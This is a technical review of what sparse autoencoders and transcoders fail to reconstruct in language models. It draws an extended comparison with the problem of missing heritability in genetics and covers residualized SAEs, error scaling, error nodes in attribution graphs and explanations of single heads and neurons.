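If two splices each add 0.5 nats alone but only 0.8 together, the overinteraction is −0.2. The team spliced standard SAEs into four layers of Pythia-1.4B and found large negative values, so the joint damage was much smaller than the sum of the separate scores. A likely reason is that the SAEs lose some of the same information, and losing it again adds no further damage. The sum also seems to understate the joint damage in some cases, as in Llama-3.1-8B, where the damage grew steeply when Chen and colleagues inserted several SAEs.

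Much of a layer's residual stream comes unchanged or nearly unchanged from earlier layers, and standard SAEs at each layer learn it again. The researchers' alternative, the residualized SAE (ReSAE), avoids this. For each pair of neighbouring layers in the chosen set, they fit a matrix and a constant vector that predict the later activation from the earlier one. They train the later SAE only on the prediction error. To reconstruct the later activation, they apply the same prediction to the earlier layer's reconstruction and add the later SAE's output.

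ReSAEs explained less of the variance than standard SAEs but kept the model's loss closer to normal in most tests. In Pythia-1.4B, they explained 78 to 86 per cent of the variance, depending on the number of active latents, compared with 82 to 90 per cent for standard SAEs. The researchers first gave every SAE the original model's activations and spliced all four reconstructions into the model. The loss was lower with ReSAEs at every setting. With 320 active latents per layer, it was 2.40 nats, compared with 2.26 for the unmodified model.

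In a more realistic test, each SAE received activations that the earlier splices had already altered. Standard SAEs did better with very few active latents, and ReSAEs did better with 160 or 320. In Gemma-2-9B, with 160 active latents and four to seven layers spliced, ReSAEs added 0.74 to 1.09 nats and standard SAEs added 1.59 to 2.37. A researcher choosing by variance explained would have picked the standard SAEs, even though they added about twice as many nats.

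Poduval and colleagues conclude that ReSAEs devote more of their capacity to information that the later layers use. Some of the lower loss could also have a simpler explanation. Each reconstruction builds on the previous one, so the fourth layer's reconstruction can draw on the active latents of all four SAEs, while a standard SAE has only its own. But the extra latents make the lower variance explained more surprising.

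In Pythia, overinteraction was much closer to zero for ReSAEs with at least 80 active latents per layer than for standard SAEs, so the ReSAEs' joint effect on the loss was easier to predict. But standard SAEs usually did better when the researchers ablated latents to remove a misleading association from a classifier without harming its accuracy. In most cases, the gap was widest when they ablated latents in all four layers at once.

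## Missing heritability and the search for an unexplained remainder

Missing heritability is the gap between two estimates of how much genetic differences matter for a trait, one from comparing relatives and the other from adding up the effects of particular DNA variants. In *Finding the missing heritability of complex diseases*, Manolio, Collins and colleagues (2009) noted that height had an estimated heritability of about 80 per cent, while the 40 or so places in the genome then linked to height explained only about 5 per cent of its variance. The missing part had acquired the nickname "dark matter" because geneticists could detect its influence but not see it. Interpretability researchers later used the same name for whatever SAEs fail to reproduce.

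Geneticists have since closed most of the gap for height, but they still disagree about how much heritability there was to find for other traits. One of the widest gaps is for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as reported by teachers, with heritability estimates of 69 per cent from twin studies and 5 per cent from association studies. Sasha Gusev gave these figures in an interview that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Missing Heritability*.

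### Three ways to estimate heritability

Most of these figures are estimates of narrow-sense heritability, the share of a trait's variance due to additive genetic effects. Broad-sense heritability also includes interactions between genes.

Twin studies rely on the fact that fraternal twins share only about half as much DNA as identical twins. Let $a$ be the additive share of the variance and $c$ the share due to the environment that twins have in common. If nothing else makes twins alike, identical twins have a correlation of $a+c$ and fraternal twins one of $a/2+c$. Subtracting removes $c$:

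$$a = 2\,(r_{\text{identical}}-r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

A correlation of 0.85 between identical twins and 0.45 between fraternal twins would give a heritability of 80 per cent. The calculation uses no DNA data. It assumes that genes do not interact and that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins'.

Genome-wide association studies test hundreds of thousands or millions of common variants, usually single-letter differences in DNA, one at a time. If a variant has frequency $f$ and each copy changes the trait by $\beta$ standard deviations, it explains a share $2f(1-f)\beta^2$ of the variance. Researchers add up these shares for the variants that pass a very strict significance test, because with so many variants a lenient test would let through thousands of false positives.

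A third method fits all the variants at once. Yang, Benyamin and colleagues (2010), in *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height*, took 3,925 people who were not close relatives and measured how similar each pair was across 294,831 variants. Some pairs of strangers are slightly more alike genetically than others. If the variants affect height, those pairs should also differ slightly less in height:

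$$\mathbb{E}\,[(y_j-y_k)^2] = 2V-2V_g A_{jk}$$

Here $A_{jk}$ is the genetic similarity of persons $j$ and $k$, $V$ is the total variance in height, and $V_g$ is the part that the variants account for. A line fitted to all 7.7 million pairs had an intercept of 1.98 and a slope of −1.01, so the variants accounted for 1.01/1.98, or 51 per cent, of the variance. A more accurate calculation on the same people gave 45 per cent, with a standard error of 8 points. In a follow-up, Yang (2011) got 44.8 per cent, with a standard error of 2.9 points. None of these estimates shows which variants affect height.

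The totals would differ even if every method worked perfectly, because the methods count different things.

| Method | Whom it compares | What the estimate includes |
|---|---|---|
| Twin studies | Identical and fraternal twins | All additive effects, some interactions, and any extra similarity in identical twins' environments |
| Association studies | Mostly unrelated people, one variant at a time | Additive effects of common variants that are large enough to detect |
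| All variants at once | Unrelated people, all measured variants together | Additive effects of the measured variants and of others that people tend to inherit with them |

### Many effects too small to detect

Yang and colleagues' result implied that most of the missing heritability of height came from common variants with tiny effects. They attributed 45 per cent of the variance in height to common variants, but earlier studies had traced only 5 per cent of the variance to specific ones.

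Larger samples can detect smaller effects. The usual test statistic for a genetic variant is roughly the number of people multiplied by the share of variance the variant explains, and it has to exceed about 30 for the variant to count as detected. A variant that explains 0.01 per cent of the variance in height would have a statistic of about 3 in a study of 30,000 people and about 540 in a study of 5.4 million.

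Yengo and colleagues ran a study of that size in 2022. In *A saturated map of common genetic variants*, they report 12,111 variants that account for nearly all of the 40 to 50 per cent of variance in height that common variants should explain. The map is complete in this sense only for people of European ancestry. The variants lie in 7,209 segments of DNA, which cover about 21 per cent of the genome according to the preprint. The map shows where the relevant DNA is, but not how it affects height.

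Larger samples have helped less with some other traits. Alexander reports that genetic scores predicted 6 per cent of the variance in years of schooling with a sample of 300,000 people, and 12 per cent with a million. Tripling the sample again raised this only to 14 per cent, far below the 40 per cent that twin studies suggest.

### Rare variants

Association studies mostly measured common variants, which are poor markers for rare ones nearby. Yang and colleagues estimated that correcting for this would raise the total from 45 to 54 per cent if the variants that affect height were about as common as the measured ones. If those variants all had frequencies below 10 per cent, the total would rise to 84 per cent, with a standard error of 16 points. Rarer variants could therefore account for the whole gap, but this calculation could not show that they did.

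Testing the idea required complete genomes. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026; online 2025) used the sequences of 347,630 people from UK Biobank, a large British health database. They fitted 40 million variants at once, including some with frequencies as low as 0.01 per cent. The variants accounted for 70.9 per cent of the variance in height, while comparing relatives in the same database gave an estimate of 88.2 per cent.

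| Study | Variance in height accounted for | Heritability estimated from relatives | Share of heritability still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manolio and colleagues | 5 per cent | 80 per cent | 94 per cent |
| Yang and colleagues | 45 per cent | 80 per cent | 44 per cent |
| *A saturated map of common genetic variants* | 40–50 per cent | 80 per cent | 38–50 per cent |
| Wainschtein and colleagues | 71 per cent | 88 per cent | 20 per cent |

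The third row is no lower than the second because Yengo and colleagues identified the variants behind a share of heritability that was already known. The last row uses a higher total than the others. Measured against 80 per cent, its missing share would be 11 per cent instead of 20.

Across 34 traits, sequenced variants accounted for an average of 88 per cent of the heritability estimated from relatives. Common variants contributed 68 percentage points and variants with frequencies below 1 per cent contributed 20. The share varied widely between traits, and was only 34 per cent for the length of telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes.

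Gusev, Bhatia and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Missing Heritability at Known GWAS Loci*, traced part of the missing heritability to regions that association studies had already identified. Similarly, 97 per cent of the rare variants that Wainschtein and colleagues linked to height were within 100,000 DNA letters of a known region.

Even rarer variants may explain some of the remainder. When Wainschtein and colleagues added 760 million of them, most heritability estimates changed little, but the estimate for number of children rose from 7.4 to 12.6 per cent, which was no longer significantly different from the 15 per cent estimated from relatives. They advise caution because the method also gave negative heritabilities for many traits. Other candidates are large rearrangements of DNA, which standard sequencing often misses, and the 8 per cent of the genome that was missing from their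 reference sequence.

A rare variant can have a large effect on its carriers and still explain little of the variance. The study's largest single association was a small deletion with a frequency of 0.8 per cent. Each copy raises the level of a blood enzyme, alkaline phosphatase, by 1.43 standard deviations, and the deletion explains about 3 per cent of the variance. If its frequency were 0.01 per cent, it would explain 0.04 per cent. A commenter on the essay *Why I am not a polygenic score nihilist* points out that rare variants that explain tiny shares of the variance have provided very important information about drug targets.

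### Interactions and phantom heritability

Narrow-sense heritability by definition includes only additive effects, so Yang and colleagues dismissed interactions between genes as an explanation for missing heritability. However, interactions can inflate the estimate of narrow-sense heritability that geneticists are trying to match.

If interactions between pairs of genes make up a share $i$ of the variance, they add $i$ to identical twins' correlation but only about $i/4$ to fraternal twins'. The twin formula then gives $a+1.5i$ instead of the additive share $a$. With an additive share of 30 per cent and an interaction share of 20 per cent, a twin study would report a heritability of 60 per cent, and geneticists who found every variant would appear to have explained only half of it.

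In *The mystery of missing heritability*, Zuk, Hechter and colleagues (2012) use the term phantom heritability for the part that would seem to be missing even if every variant were known. They modelled traits that depend on the lowest of several inputs, as a factory's output can depend on its scarcest part. Such a trait is not additive even though each input is. In an example with four inputs, twin correlations of 0.624 and 0.354 give an apparent heritability of 54 per cent. The true additive share is 25.4 per cent, so a complete list of variants would seem to explain only 47 per cent of the heritability.

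Zuk and colleagues also applied the model to Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. The 71 known regions explained 21.5 per cent of its apparent heritability. If the disease depended on three inputs, 62.8 per cent of the apparent heritability would be phantom, or 80 per cent of the missing part. They estimated that detecting the interactions directly could require a sample of around 500,000 people.

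Stringer, Derks and colleagues (2013), in *Assumptions and Properties of Limiting Pathway Models for Analysis of Epistasis*, replied that the model works less well for highly heritable traits such as height, where it can produce a lot of phantom heritability only if the twins' shared environment also has a large effect. The model also assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have the same average. In a two-input version, moving one average by a standard deviation roughly halved the phantom heritability. Positive correlations between the inputs also reduced it.

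Two newer methods provide a test. Siblings share half their DNA on average, but the proportion ranged from 37 to 62 per cent in one study. Sibling regression uses this variation, since siblings who share more DNA should be more alike if a trait is heritable. Relatedness disequilibrium regression accounts for the parents' DNA and gets most of its information from comparing people in different families. It leaves out most of the interactions that siblings share, which sibling regression picks up.

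*The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, by Gusev, compares sibling regression with methods that leave out interactions. Both give an average heritability of about 30 per cent, which suggests that interactions usually play a limited role, although the two averages come from mostly different traits. Body mass index may be an exception, with heritability estimates of 39 to 55 per cent from sibling regression and 29 to 34 per cent from the other methods.

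Experiments on yeast also found a limited role for interactions. The Molecular Ecologist's *Where's the heritability?* (2013) describes a controlled cross in which small additive effects explained much of the missing heritability. Interactions appeared in about half of the traits and were mostly small.

### A total that was too high

The gap can also exist because the estimate from relatives is too high. Manolio and colleagues warned in 2009 that variants could never account for all of an inflated estimate. They thought inflation was unlikely for height, because an early use of sibling regression had also given a heritability of 80 per cent.

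Gusev argues that inflated twin estimates explain most of the gap for the average trait. The two newer methods and the sequencing study used separate databases, but all give an average heritability of about 30 per cent. Comparisons of wider family members give 41 to 42 per cent, and twin studies of similar traits give 50 to 60. He attributes the higher estimates to environments that relatives share, and concludes that twin estimates are roughly double the true heritability.

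One possible cause of missing heritability is an interaction between genes and the household. Gusev's example, in *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, is a peanut allergy that requires both a mutation and a home without early exposure to nuts. Suppose half of people carry the mutation and half of homes lack exposure. The mutation alone explains a third of the variance, the home alone explains another third, and their interaction explains the rest. Twins grow up in the same home, so the twin formula includes the interaction in the genetic share and gives a heritability of two-thirds. A study of unrelated people would give one-third.

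Alexander thinks twin studies are mostly right. When parents are mistaken about whether their twins are identical, the twins' similarity matches their true type, so treating identical and fraternal twins differently seems to matter little. Studies of adopted children, who grow up apart from their biological relatives, give similar heritabilities. He argues that this also counts against the household explanation. He suspects the newer methods miss some rare variants and interactions.

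Noisy measurements can also lower the estimates, because random error counts as non-genetic variance. UK Biobank used a short intelligence test with a reliability of only 0.61. The sequencing study estimated the heritability of the test scores at 33 per cent, and dividing by the reliability raises this to about 54 per cent. But Alexander points out in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* that the study's estimates were also low for biological traits such as white blood cell count, and he admits that he cannot explain these results.

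Defenders and critics of twin studies both cite the sequencing study as support. Defenders emphasise that variants accounted for 88 per cent of the heritability estimated from relatives, while critics emphasise that they explained only 28 per cent of the variance in the average trait. The study is good evidence that sequencing finds most of the heritability estimated from relatives in the same study. It is weaker evidence about twin studies, because it included no twin estimate and its estimates from relatives were only about 60 per cent as high as typical twin estimates.

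These results do not settle the case of ADHD, which was not among the 34 traits. Gusev sees two possible explanations for its gap of 64 points: natural selection has kept the relevant variants rare, or the twin estimate is inflated. He favours inflation, since rare variants have added little for other traits and he sees little evidence of such strong selection. Schizophrenia has a similar gap. *Increased burden of ultra-rare structural variants* gives its heritability as 60 to 65 per cent from family studies and 24 per cent from common variants.

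### What carries over to neural networks

*From genotypes to organisms* (2020) discusses both missing heritability and neural networks in a chapter on whether a complete map from genes to organisms is feasible. It notes that engineers had built successful networks before theorists could explain why they worked. The history of missing heritability is a useful comparison for reconstruction scores, because the unexplained part of a network could be hidden in the same four ways as the missing heritability.

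The unexplained remainder could consist of many small effects. Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries recovered more of the loss, but with diminishing returns, much as geneticists found more variants with smaller effects on height when they used larger samples. The results for schooling are a reason not to assume that such progress will continue until everything is explained.

The unexplained remainder could be rare. A skill that a model needs on very few tokens barely affects its average loss, just as a rare genetic variant barely affects the variance in a trait.

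The missing heritability could involve interactions between genes. One of Alexander's commenters compares genomes to computer programs. Code determines 100 per cent of what a program does, but the commenter argues that a linear model based on which pieces of code are present would miss most of it. Adding a few simple interactions to the model would hardly help, so their failure to improve the fit would be poor evidence that interactions are unimportant. The commenter suggests testing this on programs that evolve in a simulation, but does not report a test.

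Finally, the gap could come from an error in the denominator. In genetics, an inflated heritability estimate makes explanations look worse than they are. In interpretability, the error often has the opposite effect. A weak baseline inflates the denominator of loss recovered and makes an explanation look better, as with the n-gram model in *Dmitry's Koan*.

Geneticists also learned that accounting for variance is different from identifying its causes. Yang and colleagues accounted for 45 per cent of the variance in height without identifying any of the variants responsible, and finding them took another 12 years. An SAE can likewise reconstruct most of an activation with latents that nobody can interpret.

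The answer for one trait often did not apply to others. In 2009, five regions of the genome already explained half the heritability of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, while 40 regions explained very little of the heritability of height. The unexplained remainder of a reconstruction might also differ between models, or between layers of the same model.

### What does not carry over

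Geneticists have to infer total heritability by comparing relatives, and much of the dispute over missing heritability is about that inference. Interpretability researchers can compute the total variance of a model's activations on a given text exactly. They still have to choose the text and, for loss recovered, the ablation, but they can calculate the number each choice gives.

Interpretability researchers can also examine the remainder directly, because an SAE's remainder is a vector, $x-\hat{x}$, that they can calculate for every token. They can add it back, remove it, or replace it with noise of the same size, and see how the model's output changes. Missing heritability is a difference between two estimates for a population, so nobody can point to the missing part in a particular person. Geneticists also cannot ethically run such experiments on people, so they rely instead on the random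 way parents pass on their DNA.

Running a model twice on the same text gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, so measurement noise cannot explain a poor score. A network also has no unmeasured environment, because researchers control all of its inputs.

Geneticists have an easier task in one respect, because DNA comes in discrete letters and they knew what kind of parts to look for even when they had not found the important ones. An SAE has to learn its parts, and they may not be the ones the model uses. In that case, a larger dictionary could keep reducing the remainder without getting closer to the mechanism.

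## What the unexplained remainder in language models contains

An SAE's remainder is a vector, so researchers can study it like any other activation. *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders and Bloom, 2024) lists four possible explanations for it. The SAE may be badly trained, which is the only one of the four problems that better training would help with. It may allow too few active latents. Part of the activation may be dense, meaning it varies on nearly every token and does not suit a sparse dictionary. Finally, the basic assumption behind SAEs, that activations are sums of a few meaningful directions, may be partly wrong.

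### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of the remainder a simple formula could predict. They used public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations. On 150,000 of these they fitted the best linear map from the activation to the SAE's error, and they tested the map on the rest. This splits the error into two parts:

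$$x-\hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx+c}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{r(x)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

If an SAE ignored one direction, its error along that direction would equal the activation's variation along it, and a linear map from the activation would predict that error exactly. If the error came from latents activating on the wrong tokens, a linear map would miss much of it.

Engels and colleagues summarise their result as predicting about half of the error vector and over 90 per cent of its norm, or length. The figures varied between SAEs, from 15 to 72 per cent for the vector and from 70 to 95 per cent for the squared norm. The vector was less predictable for SAEs with more latents or more active latents.

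The figure for the norm means that a linear formula can predict the size of the error on a given token, but it does not show what the SAE missed. The figure for the vector is the average score across the dimensions of the activation, which, as Shi and colleagues point out, is not the share of the total error that the map predicts. If the error had a variance of 9 in one dimension and 1 in another, and the map predicted the second perfectly and the first not at all, the average would be 50 per cent but the share of the total would be 10 per cent.

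Shrinkage explains only part of the predicted error. The SAEs' reconstructions were about 10 per cent too short, and shrinkage alone would produce an error that points in the same direction as the activation. But the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation.

Engels and colleagues then compared the two parts by training a new SAE on each. They used the errors of a Gemma 2 9B SAE for which the two parts were about equally large. The new SAEs left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained in the linear part and 59 per cent in the nonlinear part. Descriptions of their latents were also about five percentage points more accurate for the linear part. The researchers conclude that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that the original SAE had not yet learned. The gaps are small, however, and the nonlinear part must have some structure, since an SAE could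 explain 41 per cent of its variance.

Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When the researchers added either part back to the SAE's reconstruction, the loss improved roughly in proportion to the part's size, with perhaps slightly more improvement for the linear part. But this test does not show whether the SAE dropped information the model uses or added something that was not in the original activations, because either mistake would raise the loss.

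### The constant error term

Training larger dictionaries is the obvious way to reduce the remainder. When Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this, the reconstruction error fell along a curve of the form

$$\text{error}(n) = c + a\,n^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of latents. The constant $c$ is the error that would remain with an infinitely large dictionary. They suggested that activations might contain a dense, unstructured part, such as Gaussian noise.

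A control experiment by Shi and colleagues supports this idea. The exponent $b$ was about 0.04 on random Gaussian data, compared with 0.26 on activations of the same dimension from GPT-2 small. Doubling the dictionary therefore cuts the part of the error that follows the curve by 3 per cent on noise and by 16 per cent on real activations. A component that behaved like noise would shrink so little over any practical range of dictionary sizes that it would look like a constant.

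Engels and colleagues found a similar curve for SAEs with about 60 active latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The fraction of variance unexplained was $0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, so nearly all the improvement came from a reduction in the linear part. The table combines their curve with the rough assumption that the nonlinear part is always 16 per cent of the total variance, which is about half the unexplained variance for the smallest dictionary.

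| Latents | Total variance unexplained | Nonlinear part | Linear part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31 per cent | 16 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 131,072 | 25 per cent | 16 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 1,048,576 | 22 per cent | 16 per cent | 6 per cent |
| No limit (extrapolated) | 19 per cent | 16 per cent | 3 per cent |

By this curve, reducing the total to 20 per cent would take about 16 million latents.

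Larger SAEs also did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues could predict a large SAE's error on each token quite well by multiplying a small SAE's error on that token by a single constant. This would not have worked if each increase in size had completely fixed a new set of contexts. Instead, the same contexts remained difficult, and the errors on them shrank slowly as the SAEs grew.

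The constant is an extrapolation, and Shi and colleagues warn against treating it as a proven limit for every method. A curve without a constant can also fit a narrow range of sizes. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted such a curve to dictionaries with 8,192 to 32,768 latents per layer and found that each doubling cut the unexplained variance by about 11 per cent. This fourfold range is too narrow to show whether the improvement would eventually stop.

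The constant also depends on sparsity. Engels and colleagues held the number of active latents fixed along their curve, but the nonlinear part was smaller in SAEs with more active latents. Some of the apparent floor therefore comes from the limit researchers set on active latents to keep explanations readable.

Finding better activations for the existing latents did much less. Engels and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents. This cut the unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. SAEs trained on the attention and MLP outputs that feed into the same layer did slightly better, predicting 4 to 14 per cent of the nonlinear error. Some of what looks like noise at one site therefore has identifiable causes elsewhere in the model.

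### Rare and nested features

Rare features are likely to remain in the error because a latent for a common feature reduces the average error more than one for a rare feature. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work at Anthropic on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, where a concept's frequency predicted whether an SAE had learned a latent for it.

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so researchers use artificial data to test how many features sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. In one version, a few directions were active often and most only rarely. Three of the four types of SAE found just 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, although explained variance reached 71 per cent. The fourth, a TopK SAE, found 43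 per cent. Nearly all the directions the SAEs found were among the most frequently active.

The TopK result shows the effect of rarity most clearly. When every direction was equally common, TopK SAEs found 99.9 per cent of them. The other three types did badly even then, so rarity cannot be their only problem. The artificial directions were also independent of one another, whereas concepts in text are often related.

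*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a theory of which features the best possible dictionary can leave out. A feature can stay in the remainder if it still varies widely while the dictionary's latents are off. But a feature that appears only with another cannot be left out completely. If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, the latent for "dog" has to absorb some of the "labrador" direction.

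For example, suppose that one dog token in ten is about labradors, and the dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors. The squared error is lowest when the dog latent's direction includes a tenth of the labrador direction. The remainder contains the other nine-tenths on labrador tokens, and minus one-tenth on every other dog token, even though those tokens aren't about labradors. A missing feature can thus affect both the remainder and a latent that seems to have a clear meaning.

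The same work trained SAEs on web pages and tested them on other kinds of text. The clearest signs of missing structure came from code, where latents that tracked formatting or unusual bytes in web pages were active on whitespace. Indentation carries meaning in code, so an SAE trained on code would be more likely to represent it. The remainder therefore depends on the SAE's training text as well as on the model.

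### Comparing SAE errors with random errors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors with random errors of the same size in the residual stream of GPT-2 small. For each activation, he measured the distance to the SAE's reconstruction, then moved the activation the same distance in a random direction and ran the rest of the model. Across two million tokens, the SAE's reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random errors did, measured by KL divergence. The ratio was lower, 0.9 to 1.7, for SAEs trained on attention outputs.

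Gurnee ruled out some simple explanations for why reconstructions do more damage than random errors. Correcting the length of the reconstructions did not remove the gap. Replacing the activation at only one token did not remove it either, so errors building up over a passage are not the only cause. The gap varied a great deal between tokens. Some reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random error, while others did far more than any of 500 random errors at the same token.

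Wes Gurnee called the errors pathological, but later work suggests that this was too strong. Stefan Heimersheim, working with Jake Mendel and separately with Daniel Lee, changed the comparison by moving the activation along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction. Engels and colleagues report that SAE errors then no longer looked unusually harmful.

GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and a random direction mixes all of them, including many that have little effect on the later layers. Real activations differ from one another along directions that the later layers use, and SAE errors apparently lie along those directions too. Leaving 10 per cent of the variance unexplained therefore damages the model's output more than random noise of the same size would.

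The comparison also depends on the layer. In a partial replication on early layers of GPT-2 small, random errors did great damage at the first attention layer, which is unusually sensitive to any noise.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Circuit tracing shows the remainder as error nodes in a graph. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder uses sparse latents to predict an MLP's output from its input, and in the cross-layer version each latent can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs. Each graph has an error node for every layer and token. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so anyone tracing a cause back through the graph has to stop there.

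Adding the error nodes makes the substitute's output exactly match the original model's. The match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence for the explanation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for the given input, since every input has its own errors. Without the error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as that model on 50 per cent of prompts.

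Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through error nodes. Let $\hat{A}_{v,u}$ be the share of node $v$'s input that comes directly from node $u$, ignoring whether the effect is positive or negative. Adding up paths of every length gives the total influence of one node on another:

$$B = \hat{A}+\hat{A}^2+\hat{A}^3+\cdots$$

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output $t$ that starts from the prompt's tokens and never passes through an error node:

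$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{prompt tokens}} B_{t,e}$$

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. If $f_v$ is the share of node $v$'s direct input that does not come from error nodes, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\,f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

where the output itself counts with a weight of 1.

Suppose the output gets 90 per cent of its input from latent 2 and the rest from an error node. Latent 2 gets half its input from latent 1 and half from another error node, and latent 1 gets all its input from the prompt. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.45. The completeness score is (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 1)/(1 + 0.9 + 0.45), or 0.77. The error node feeding latent 2 halves the replacement score but has much less effect on the completeness score.

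The table compares figures from Ameisen and colleagues with newer ones from Zhuo and colleagues and from *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders.

| Model and type of transcoder | Activation error | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, cross-layer (Ameisen and colleagues) | 11.5 per cent | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, cross-layer (*CLT-Forge*) | 20–30 per cent | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
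| Qwen3-8B, cross-layer, JumpReLU (Zhuo and colleagues) | 32.2 per cent | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Qwen3-8B, cross-layer, fixed number of latents per layer (Zhuo and colleagues) | 27.6 per cent | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3-8B, cross-layer, one budget for all layers (Zhuo and colleagues) | 27.1 per cent | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The first row has the lowest activation error and the lowest completeness. The studies used different models and prompts, so this does not mean that better reconstruction makes graphs worse. But even within Zhuo and colleagues' experiment, the JumpReLU version had the highest activation error and the second-best replacement score. They attribute that score to its larger number of active latents, 452 per token instead of 360, which gave influence more paths around the error nodes.

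The error also varies widely between layers, which the averages don't show. In the version with a fixed number of latents per layer, the unexplained variance in Qwen3-8B was 5 to 12 per cent in the first few layers, over 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19, and under 4 per cent in the last layer. Zhuo and colleagues excluded tokens with massive activations, nearly all of them at the start of a passage, so these did not distort the figures.

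An average score can also hide poor reconstruction on particular prompts. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware, written in scrambled letters, that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. Such text differs from most of the transcoder's training data. The average scores came from more ordinary prompts, and Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly.

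The graphs that people read usually score lower than the full graphs because researchers first remove nodes with little influence. For one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes and 0.70 for the default version with 55 nodes.

Error nodes contain only part of what a graph fails to explain. Ameisen and colleagues take the model's attention patterns as given. If a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" made the model predict "Sally" again. It does not show why an attention head attended to that word, which is the interesting part of the computation. No error node marks this gap, so a graph with a perfect replacement score could still have it.

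A perfect score is also easy to get without interpretation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that a graph made from all of a model's original MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0, because there is no remainder. The website Neuronpedia uses a stricter version of the scores that counts only the latents someone has sorted into groups. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines both scores this way, so its figures are not comparable with those of Ameisen and colleagues, even though the scores have the same names.

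Removing the error nodes shows how much a circuit depends on them. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Samuel Marks and others on circuits made of SAE latents. Removing the errors at residual-stream sites severely disrupted the model, while removing them at attention and MLP outputs did less harm. Residual-stream errors probably matter more because they affect everything the model has computed up to that layer.

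### Single heads and neurons

Researchers have also asked what an explanation of a single component leaves out. Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues discuss three examples in an online dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023).

The first is the induction head. The strict hypothesis is that this head predicts whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token. Nanda's side proposed replacing the head with a short program that does this, then comparing the loss with the losses when the head is mean-ablated and when it is left intact. The program would recover an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the head's effect, which a participant thought about right given earlier results from causal scrubbing. The dialogue gives no further details, so the figure is rough.

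The remaining 80 to 90 per cent may still be a kind of induction. The participants mention heads that match several preceding tokens instead of one, select between two earlier continuations, or handle words that the tokeniser has split differently. A low score for the strict rule therefore suggests that the rule is too simple rather than that the head mainly does something unrelated.

Nanda cited a copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small as the best example of explaining a component on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, this head lowers that word's probability. Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing found that the head kept 77 per cent of its effect on the loss when they restricted it to this behaviour. They also had a more specific account of what determines where the head attends. When they kept only the information that mattered under this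 account, the figure fell to 30 to 40 per cent.

Both figures describe the same head, but the higher one supports a claim about what the head does and the lower one a claim about how it does it. Nanda also recalled, though he was not sure of the details, that the team had examined random cases where the head helped most but which their automatic test had not classified as copy suppression, and had mostly found variants of copy suppression. If so, much of the missing 23 per cent came from an imprecise definition.

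The third example is a neuron active on French text. One sceptic in the dialogue doubted that "French neuron" was a good description. A model has several such neurons, and they probably do not all do the same job. Each probably does something more specific, so much of its value to the model would lie in the difference between its real activation and the activation the label predicts. Nanda agreed that the neuron probably had a subtler role. He added that his team had studied it only on proceedings of the European Parliament and had not tried hard to show that it was active only on French.

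A label can explain most of the variance in a neuron's activation and still miss the variation that later layers use. Suppose the neuron is off for other languages, and French makes up 10 per cent of the text. On French tokens, its activation is 2 or 4, equally often. The label "French" predicts 3 for every French token and explains 89 per cent of the variance. But if other neurons also detect French, the later layers may depend on this one only for the difference between 2 and 4, which the label does not capture.

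### Structure, noise or damage from the ablation

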